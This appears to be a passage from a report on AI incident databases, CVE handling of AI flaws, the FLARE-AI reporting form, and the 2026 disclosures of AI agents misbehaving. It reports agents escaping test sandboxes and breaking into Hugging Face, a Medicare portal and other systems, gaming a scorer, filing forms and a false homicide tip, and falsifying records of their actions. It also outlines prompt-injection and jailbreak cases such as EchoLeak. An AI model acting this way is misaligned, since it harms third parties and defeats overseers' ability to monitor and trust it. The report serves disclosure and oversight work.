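The share of harms that reach a database also varies from place to place. Reading about election deepfakes in Kosovo led Daniel Atherton, an AIID editor, to search the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Without his search, people relying on international news would not have learned of most of these cases.

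As of May 2024, four named contributors had submitted about half of the AIID's incidents, and Atherton alone accounted for 23%. The Guardian was the largest single source of reports. In AIAAIC, the United States accounted for 47% of incidents and India for 2.3%. The number of articles about an incident is also a poor guide to how much attention it received. *From Incidents to Insights* reports that one prolific contributor stopped adding articles when the new ones became repetitive or time ran out. Projects that reuse the data inherit these gaps. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a system that uses language models to sort the AIID's reports under five classification schemes. This can make the data more consistent, but it can't add harms that nobody submitted.

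The entries also vary in scale, though each adds one to the total. Incident 1824 is a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly used AI voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 people. In Incident 1825, a self-driving bus hit a stone wall in Toyooka, Japan, without injuring anyone.

The causes of most incidents remain unknown, which limits what engineers can learn from even the best-documented entries. One exception is the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. *From Incidents to Insights* describes a 2022 study of the crash by Carl Macrae, who identified 24 sources of risk, including the car's software and the way the company organised its work. He could do this because official investigators had examined the crash and published their findings, which they have not done for most of the failures in these databases.

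## Reporting flaws in AI models: CVE's scope, specialist registers and FLARE-AI

AI incident databases mostly record things that have already gone wrong in public, so a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI product before it hurts anyone usually has to report it elsewhere. If the flaw is a security hole in software that customers install, she can normally get a CVE ID for it. But many AI flaws are of other kinds. For example, users may be able to talk a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, or a hiring tool may score women lower. To report these, she has to choose among a dozen forms with different questions and different rules about who sees the answers.

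### Which AI flaws can get a CVE ID

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", as well as damage to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under the program's rules, a CNA that can't clearly decide whether an issue is a vulnerability should err on the side of assigning an ID, so that people can at least discuss the "vulnerability-like" issue under one name.

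The hard cases depend on what counts as a security policy. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for help with weapons, and a user gets round the refusal with a cleverly worded prompt (a *jailbreak*). The user has broken the developer's content policy but has not read anyone's files, altered any data or shut anything down. In a rough parallel, the rules on detection software say that getting past a detector should not count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to catch a specific pattern and fails. By that standard, most jailbreaks would not count as vulnerabilities if the chatbot's refusal is a kind of filter, but they might if it is a security control, like a password check.

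When the programme's AI Working Group surveyed members on which such cases deserved an ID, the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025). By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for companies that release AI products. It covered prompt injection, in which an AI system treats an outsider's text as an instruction, and bugs in how software loads model files. The group told the Board that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, and the Board discussed whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post (CVE Program minutes). The programme's public forum on AI in July 2026, for which more than 700 people registered, was about using AI to find vulnerabilities in software of all kinds (CVE Program (2026)).

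NVIDIA, a chip company that also publishes AI models and software, wants a stricter rule. Its article *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for giving a model its own ID: whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether an ID would help users fix a problem in that particular model or merely restate a weakness that all models share. The article compares a model to a database behind an insecure website. An attacker can extract the database's contents by sending hostile queries through the site, but the database is working as designed, and the fault is in the site. NVIDIA allows one exception, for models deliberately poisoned during training, because users need to know which file to avoid.

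The second test is more convincing. A customer learns very little from an ID meaning "users can jailbreak this model" if the same is true of every competing model. The first test is weaker because a chatbot, unlike a database, is meant to refuse some requests. The database comparison also holds only if a careful application can make up for the model's weaknesses, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably for prompt injection.

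OpenAI is the CNA for its own products. Its CVE policy, published in November 2025, excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses" and directs reports of them to other channels (OpenAI, 2025). The company also says it will generally not reserve IDs for flaws on its own servers. The second exclusion may matter more, because most people use ChatGPT over the internet, and even an undisputed security hole in that service would usually get no public ID. This is in tension with the CVE rule that a CNA may not refuse an ID solely because a product runs in the cloud, though the word "generally" allows OpenAI to make exceptions.

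### EchoLeak: an ID for a flaw on Microsoft's servers

Microsoft did assign an ID to a flaw of this kind. Its assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot can read a user's email and documents. In January 2025 researchers at the startup Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot disclose confidential data by emailing the user, who didn't have to click on anything. They called the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately.

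Microsoft took five months to fix it. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss said this was very long for such a flaw. He said the delay was partly because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn about a new kind of problem. Microsoft attempted a fix in April and found further problems in May. Aim waited until the repair was complete before publishing, hoping that other vendors with similar flaws would "wake up". Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

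The public record for CVE-2025-32711, which GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, gives little detail. Microsoft reserved the identifier on 9 April and published the record on 11 June with a one-sentence description. The field for affected versions contains only a dash. A tag marks Copilot as an "exclusively hosted service", which means customers had no copy of their own to update. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the NVD rated it at 7.5 because its analysts did not think the damage could spread beyond Copilot or that an attacker could alter data.

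A CVE Record is more useful when customers run the software themselves than it was for EchoLeak, where customers had nothing left to do by the time the record appeared. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a product for managing software projects that companies can install on their own servers. The flaw let an attacker read private entries in a project's list of tasks and bugs. The record lists the versions that fixed it (17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2), so an administrator can tell whether to update.

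The EchoLeak record still gives researchers and rival vendors a common name for the flaw, but a rival checking its own assistant would learn little from it. Ezell and colleagues point out that Copilot may have failed to distinguish the attacker's commands from the user's requests, or may have recognised the commands as malicious and followed them anyway. The two failures would probably need different fixes. An investigator would need documentation of Copilot's defences and a log of Microsoft's changes to find out which failure occurred and whether the patch was adequate.

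AI flaws are also hard to find on the CVE list. GitLab's record uses CWE-1427, the weakness type for prompt injection, but Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, the much broader type for injection attacks in general, so a search for CWE-1427 will miss it. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of AI agents just to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into those unrelated to AI, those about the AI supply chain, and those about attacks on AI itself. Published counts can be badly out of date. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the list contained only two CVEs related to machine learning, neither of them EchoLeak or the GitLab flaw.

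### A jailbreak that works on many companies' models

In April 2025 CERT/CC, Carnegie Mellon University's centre for coordinating vulnerability reports, published a warning about two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' AI services. According to the warning, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), an attacker could use them to obtain illicit or dangerous content. The first affected Gemini, ChatGPT and DeepSeek, among others. CERT/CC gave the pair its own identifier, VU#667211.

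Such a jailbreak would be hard to fit into a CVE Record. Each company would have the right of first refusal to assign IDs for its own product, and OpenAI's policy excludes jailbreaks. If the others agreed to assign IDs, they would have to decide how many. The rules call for separate IDs when products don't share vulnerable code, but a prompt that works on every product suggests a common cause. The companies would also struggle to list affected versions, because they can change a hosted model without giving users a new version number. They could not easily say when the flaw was fixed, because a reworded prompt may still succeed after a developer trains its model to refuse the published one.

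| | GitLab flaw | EchoLeak | April 2025 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | GitLab | Microsoft | Each company whose service is affected |
| Affected versions | Listed in the record | None listed | No version numbers common to the services |
| Who has to act | Customers, by updating | Microsoft | Each company separately |
| How an outsider can check the fix | Compare version numbers | Rely on Microsoft or repeat the attack | Keep testing, without ever being certain |
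| Public number | CVE-2024-3303 | CVE-2025-32711 | VU#667211, from CERT/CC |

The CVE list divided AI flaws in a similar way before chatbots were common. *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024) describes two cases involving security products. Proofpoint's email filter gave users so much information about its decisions that outsiders could copy the underlying model. That flaw received a CVE ID, and Proofpoint fixed it by making the filter disclose less. Researchers also found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's detector. CERT published a note about this flaw, but it did not get a CVE ID. Proofpoint could repair the software around its model, whereas Cylance's model was itself making the wrong decision. Cattell and Ghosh note that similar models tend to share such failures and that current technology may not be able to remove them, so companies often treat reports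 about them as out of scope.

### AVID and MITRE's incident sharing

AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, accepts many of the flaws that CVE leaves out. The AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit, runs it as a public collection of user-submitted cases, sorted under security, ethics and performance. A hiring tool that marks down women would fit under ethics, although no attacker is involved. The submission form is short, with 13 to 19 fields, six of them compulsory. Longpre and colleagues found no process for passing AVID's reports on to the companies concerned or to other organisations, so a researcher who records a flaw there still has to find the developer and persuade it to act.

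MITRE, which also runs the CVE Program, collects accounts of attacks on AI systems through AI Incident Sharing. The scheme is part of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. An organisation describes what happened to it, and MITRE anonymises the account before sharing it with other participants. The scheme resembles the industry sharing centres in cybersecurity more than it resembles CVE. Submitters can't stay anonymous to MITRE, and they can't use the form to disclose an incident publicly.

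MITRE's form has 53 fields, the most of any that Longpre and colleagues examined, and 15 are compulsory. A company with a security team may be willing to fill it in after an attack, since it needs most of the answers for its own investigation, but a student who has found a jailbreak probably won't be. The scheme also concentrates on attacks that have happened, so the student has no incident to describe.

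### From vulnerabilities to flaws

Cattell and Ghosh proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which would keep the cybersecurity custom of telling the vendor first but change what counts as a valid report. It would cover bias and other problems outside security, and allow for the mistakes that every machine-learning model makes. A spam filter that lets through thousands of bad emails may still be performing as well as its maker promised, so a report about it becomes useful when it shows an easy, repeatable way past the filter.

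Proving that a model makes too many mistakes takes statistics. Suppose the vendor of the invented invoice agent says that it misreads 1% of invoices, and a customer tests it on 100 handwritten invoices and finds three errors. If the vendor's figure is right, a test of this size will still produce three or more errors about 8% of the time, so the vendor can reasonably call it bad luck. If the customer tests 1,000 handwritten invoices and finds the same 3% error rate, bad luck is no longer a plausible explanation, because the chance of 30 or more errors at the vendor's rate is less than one in a million. A customer may therefore need hundreds of tests to prove this sort of flaw, while one demonstration is often enough to prove a security hole.

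The customer also needs to know what the vendor promised. A vendor that never stated an error rate, or never said whether the agent could read handwriting, can dismiss almost any result. Cattell and Ghosh therefore proposed using *model cards*, short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits, to define what counts as a flaw, with an adjudication process to decide whether a report is valid. They saw a risk that a report could look damning but reveal nothing wrong, and that a vendor could reject a valid report on statistical grounds that nobody outside can check.

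Organisers tried a version of this in 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Participants received detailed model cards and prepared statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. Longpre and colleagues say the event showed that structured testing by outsiders is feasible at scale. The setting was easier than most because the organisers supplied the model cards and the panel, and a researcher in dispute with a company may have neither.

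Ghosh later worked with Shayne Longpre and many others on *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which argues that developers can't find all the serious flaws in general-purpose AI by themselves. The paper calls for standard flaw reports and agreed rules for researchers. It asks developers to accept reports on a broad range of flaws and to promise legal protection to people who test in good faith. It also proposes shared infrastructure to distribute reports on flaws that affect several companies.

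*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how organisations test AI systems by attacking them, makes similar recommendations and describes how a coordination centre could distribute reports. Recipients would subscribe to tags. For example, Meta would receive all reports tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its models, and a government agency would receive all those tagged as affecting cybersecurity. Someone who discovered a jailbreak like those of April 2025 could write one report and tag every model it worked on.

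### Twelve forms compared

FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is an attempt to build part of that infrastructure. They first compared 12 existing reporting forms. Four come from AI developers (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google), three from security organisations (CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE), and one from 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI. The other four come from AVID, the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD. The OECD's is a framework that some governments use internally, not a public form.

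| Form | What it accepts | Fields (compulsory) | Anonymous reports | Route to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 7 (4) | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes |
| AVID | Vulnerabilities and hazards in any system | 13–19 (6) | No | Yes |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
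| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 28–45 (18–20) | No | No |
| MITRE | Incidents in any system | 53 (15) | No | No |

A longer form doesn't always collect the information recipients need. Companies and coordinators said they must know whether a flaw is already public, or soon will be, to decide how urgently to deal with it, but only CERT/CC and Google ask about this.

Many AI researchers did not know about the reporting routes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. People who found the right company could be unsure whether it would accept their report. Google's bounty programme defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts reports of only three. Some people post their jailbreaks on social media instead. A few flaws are legally risky to report, because possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime. This applies especially to image generators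 that produce child sexual abuse material, yet the survey found guidance on this only in the AIID's form.

Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The largest groups were 14 academics and nine employees of AI developers. People who file reports wanted few questions and warned that a long form would put others off, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. Academics doubted that an outsider could answer some of the questions, such as whether training data or a company's hidden instructions had caused a flaw. They also pointed out that a single severity rating can mislead. A chatbot that flatters its users may do little harm to each user but a good deal to society, so FLARE-AI's form now asks for two ratings.

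### How FLARE-AI handles a report

In the earlier invented example, a researcher finds in February that an invoice agent obeys text hidden in attachments. Her answers to FLARE-AI's two sorting questions, about harm and bad intent, classify the finding as a vulnerability, so the form shows her the questions for that type of report. Other answers lead to questions for a hazard, a security incident or an incident without an attacker. A third yes-or-no question is whether the flaw involves child sexual abuse material. If she answered yes, the form would block the submission and direct her to the appropriate authorities.

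Only six fields are required, but she can fill in up to 30. She can answer "unknown" if she can't tell which model the agent uses. Her contact details are optional, though she is encouraged to give them so that the vendor can ask her questions.

FLARE-AI turns her answers into a structured file that other organisations' software can read. It can convert the report into CERT/CC's format and map its fields to AVID's categories and to the CWE types and severity scores that accompany a CVE Record. This saves her from describing the flaw again on each form, but a CNA must still decide whether the flaw qualifies for a CVE ID.

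She can download the file and send it herself, or have FLARE-AI send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the system and the type of flaw, then delivers the report by email or through a direct link to the recipient's software. By default it keeps no copy, which protects her privacy and avoids creating a central store of unrepaired flaws that attackers would want to steal.

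FLARE-AI can distribute the report but can't make anyone act on it. The report also probably won't reach many of the other 200 companies whose agents have the same weakness, because she can't name products she has never tested. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread through the AI supply chain, from a model or service to the products built on it.

A bigger worry is that recipients already have more reports than they can handle. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports of the same jailbreak with slightly different prompts could flood the system, and suggested software that recognises reports with the same meaning. At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, some participants described a tenfold or greater rise in vulnerability reports, and many complained of AI-written ones that looked professional but were wrong. A tool that sends one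 report to ten organisations could make ten teams check the same mistake. FLARE-AI asks for evidence and steps to reproduce the flaw, which should help, but both are optional.

### What the tests showed and who has adopted it

In the user studies, security researchers used early versions of FLARE-AI to report real flaws they had previously found. They encountered ambiguous terms, missing "unknown" options and no place to explain uploaded files, and the developers fixed these problems. The sessions helped improve the form, but they did not measure whether people report more flaws with FLARE-AI or whether companies sort and fix them faster. Longpre and colleagues list both as questions for later research.

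The sorting questions may also need more work. A sample report published with FLARE-AI describes researchers who extracted confidential details of OpenAI's models in a test. The report is marked as an incident that has already caused harm. This is defensible if a breach of OpenAI's policy counts as harm, but another researcher might call the same finding a vulnerability and route it differently.

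Longpre and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Most of the people they consulted work in North America or Europe. Large companies can connect their systems to FLARE-AI more easily than small ones. Some recipients will need details that no single form can collect. Any list of reportable flaws involves a judgement about how AI should behave, which others may dispute. Researchers can still face legal trouble for the testing that led to a report, because FLARE-AI can't grant them a safe harbour.

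FLARE-AI was at an early stage of adoption when the paper appeared, with a public demonstration site and open-source code. CERT/CC, MITRE, the AIID, Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models), the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had taken part in its development, and several had committed to connecting to its routing system. These are the right organisations to involve, but a commitment to connect does not show that reports lead to repairs, and the paper gives no figures for reports sent, answered or acted upon. FLARE-AI also does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a company with a legal duty to report an incident has to file separately.

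## What AI companies disclosed about their agents' misbehaviour in 2026

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached other people's computers during training or testing. The public learned many of the details from the companies themselves. Outside researchers can test a finished product, but they can't watch what an agent does inside its developer's own test environment. The companies had little legal obligation to disclose the details, since US law doesn't generally require AI developers to report dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*).

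### Five cases and their dates

In June an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July other OpenAI agents escaped from their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Anthropic's models filed the 20 visa applications mentioned earlier and sent Philadelphia police an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved homicide.

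| Case | Event | Company noticed | Victim or government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, by Australia's prime minister |
| Google's Gemini and three companies | No date given | No date given | No date given | After nearly two months, when a newspaper asked |
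| Anthropic and the visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | Early October | 9 October |

Most of the Medicare dates, which are in Australian time, come from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) gives the dates for the visa applications. The detection date for the police tip comes from Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), which links to a local broadcaster. Fischer and Presta give only the interval for Gemini.

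In all four cases with dates, the company took longer to notice the event than to tell the victim, though complaints about delay tend to focus on how long a company kept quiet. The false tip went unnoticed for 72 days, and Anthropic told the police within 11 days of finding it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach and at least 29 more to report it. A law requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have eliminated most of OpenAI's reporting delay, but it would not have made the company notice the breach sooner.

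### What OpenAI and METR published about Hugging Face

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI, a customer, contacted it the next day to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. OpenAI published a first account the next day.

On 26 August OpenAI followed with a 38-page technical report, the fullest company account of any of the five cases. OpenAI had given its agents a shared server for installing software. The agents used it to leave one another messages, and later found ways to reach the internet through it. They then got into parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, using weaknesses in its systems and login credentials that people had accidentally exposed online, and copied four private collections of code.

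The report describes missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet when they shouldn't. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the server. They rebuilt it, and testing resumed on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet by the next day.

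Another developer can use this to check whether its own supposedly isolated agents share a server, and whether the people who answer alarms would recognise agents talking to one another. OpenAI also says that a monitor it has since deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of this claim, which would be a strong argument for such monitors if confirmed.

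OpenAI reported the weaknesses in the server software to its maker, JFrog, and one is now listed in the CVE system as CVE-2026-66384. Other companies that use the software can look up that vulnerability and fix it. The listing won't help them understand why agents went looking for a vulnerability, which is the more important question for an AI developer.

The report covers people in less detail than software. Its narrative describes the decision of 27 June in only one sentence, and OpenAI is separately reviewing how it responds to misbehaviour during training and testing. The report also identifies one affected service only as "Organization 1". OpenAI found no harm to that service beyond the misuse of one user's account, but the service's other customers can't ask about this unless they know which service it was.

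METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated why the agents acted as they did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which are step-by-step records of each agent's actions and reasoning. It found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

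Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, because the test's designers hadn't realised that some of the weaknesses in it couldn't be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers anyway. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would also check their methods, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Journalists could not have discovered any of this without the transcripts. Developers who read about it can take the simple precaution of removing impossible tasks from their tests.

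METR disclosed the tight limits on its work. OpenAI chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR says that, apart from the cuts it points out in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

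METR also worried that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this influenced some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the terms of the investigation and asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", referring to the US agency that investigates plane crashes. The comparison is fair because the NTSB doesn't need an airline's invitation, whereas METR could see only what OpenAI agreed to show it.

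METR wants more thorough investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's fixes address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish the basic facts sooner.

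OpenAI may not have had to publish any of this. California officials said the break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

### What Anthropic learned and published

The best evidence that these disclosures help other developers is Anthropic's statement, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that the July announcement by OpenAI, a competitor, prompted it to investigate its own tests. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and on 30 July reported three incidents in which its models had gained access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports the company's explanation that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

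Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that it needed several. These included clear limits in the agents' instructions, a check that the environment was sealed, and monitoring that allowed intervention during a test. Without OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic might not have known about its own agents' break-ins for months. Companies leave out this kind of benefit to others when they weigh whether disclosure is in their own interest.

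In a follow-up letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, some members of Congress asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July, such as unexpected network traffic. Anthropic had not answered that question in August. They also asked who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and pointed out that OpenAI had already published a full technical report. The alarms OpenAI missed were some of the most useful facts in that report, so Anthropic's silence on the same subject left a real gap.

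The visa applications and the police tip belong to a later batch of cases, which Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four categories, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. The paper leaves out the names of the organisations involved and limits the detail about each case, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic describes the real-world effects as minimal.

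Even so, the report contains a lesson that other developers could apply immediately. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic had told its model to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the explanation that the instructions banned logins, purchases and destructive submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". The report did not give the scale of the visa case, but a State Department official told Curi and colleagues how many applications the model had filed and when.

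On 9 October Curi and colleagues noted that the big AI companies had for several weeks been publishing more accounts of their models going wrong. Having more published cases makes it hard to dismiss the Hugging Face or Medicare incident as a freak event and lets other developers look for patterns, but it can't show how common misbehaviour is. According to Information Age, OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Readers can't tell whether the runs OpenAI hasn't written about were harmless or whether its review missed problems in them.

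### Complaints about delay, and the replies

OpenAI's handling of the Medicare breach angered the Australian government. At 2.42am on 10 September the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, provides for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff check that inbox once a day and didn't see the message until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email, so the government was responsible for part of the delay.

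In the email, OpenAI said that a model had read internal files on the server, reported no evidence that it had seen patients' records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI reported this break-in by its own agent through a channel meant for people who find security weaknesses, so the message joined the same queue as hobbyists' tips. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's acting prime minister earlier in September without mentioning the breach.

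OpenAI said it had meant to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its wish to get the facts right is reasonable, but Services Australia didn't need a complete account to start repairing its portal. The weakness was still there when the agency's staff tested for it in mid-September, a month after OpenAI recorded the breach.

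OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) quotes the company: "We are sorry and working to do better in the future". OpenAI also called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident", according to the same article. It agreed to send its chief strategy officer to answer questions from a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", the Associated Press reported in *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). After the apology he said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public.

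Philadelphia police also called the time Anthropic took to detect and report the false tip "unacceptable". In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". This addresses the delay in detecting the tip, which was longer than the delay in reporting it. A White House task force on advanced AI was harsher, warning all AI companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", but it did not specify the penalty.

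Google's disclosure was the least voluntary of the five. Fischer and Presta report that the company told the public about Gemini's three break-ins only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. This kind of disclosure adds detail to a story that was coming out anyway, because the newspaper had already heard about it.

### Whether outsiders could tell what was missing

Anthropic's fairly detailed account of its search for incidents shows how easily a company can miss one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that its hurried July search left out a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August because they were gathering material to share with METR, an outside investigator, and they then found a fourth incident, from January.

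Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, and the company's AI model, Claude, reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents again is limited evidence that the search missed no others. A search with a 25% chance of missing each incident would still find all four about 32% of the time (0.75⁴). The claim that there were no others "as serious" also depends on how Anthropic ranks harm. A month later it published the visa and police cases, which it considers significantly less severe than the break-ins. The Philadelphia police might rank them differently, and outsiders can't see what other incidents Anthropic has judged less serious.

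The transcripts may not be fully reliable. METR found that OpenAI's agents had researched ways to alter the records of their actions. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had in some places made it look as if they had run a different command. All the examples METR saw were small, but companies search such records to find incidents, so even an honest company can't be certain that it has found them all.

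Outsiders filled some gaps in the companies' disclosures. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published an incident from its own tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which appeared 11 weeks later, reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. Merken and Scarcella mention further incidents that outside researchers have linked to OpenAI's agents. Much of the Medicare timeline became public only in late November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request.

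Voluntary disclosure therefore gave other developers specific lessons they could use, and led at least one to discover break-ins of its own. But nobody could confirm that a company had reported everything. Outsiders can catch an omission only if somebody outside the company noticed the event, as Hugging Face did. In Philadelphia, the notification email for the false tip went to spam, and the police learned of the tip only because Anthropic found it and told them.

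## Reporting rules in the United States: state duties and federal voluntary channels

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law requiring AI developers to report their worst safety incidents to the state. Officials said the break-in fell below the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies have since written a definition that fits the break-in much better, but no federal law requires companies to report incidents that meet it.

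### What a developer must tell California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, explains that the law is meant to avoid both the risk of locking in bad rules by regulating AI early and the risk of leaving people exposed to serious harm by waiting. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to publish those practices, and gives the state some means of checking. Incident reports are meant to supply evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank generally wary of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

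The duty to report falls on "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A developer with 10,000 of them would reach the threshold after

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 289 days. Few companies can afford this. The vendor of the invented invoice agent, which builds on another company's model, would have no duty to report. The law encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

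Reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The reporting section of the law, reproduced on the legal site Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The developer can amend its report to the office as it learns more, so it can report before finishing its investigation.

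California law requires the form to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The office could ask for more, but the law doesn't require a developer to give the cause, the model version or the fix. CISA's form for security incidents has at least 28 fields. A few sentences could satisfy California's minimum, whereas OpenAI needed 38 pages to give other developers a usable explanation of the Hugging Face break-in.

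Members of the public can also file reports through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. A victim such as Hugging Face could therefore report an attack that the developer hadn't noticed. However, the office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

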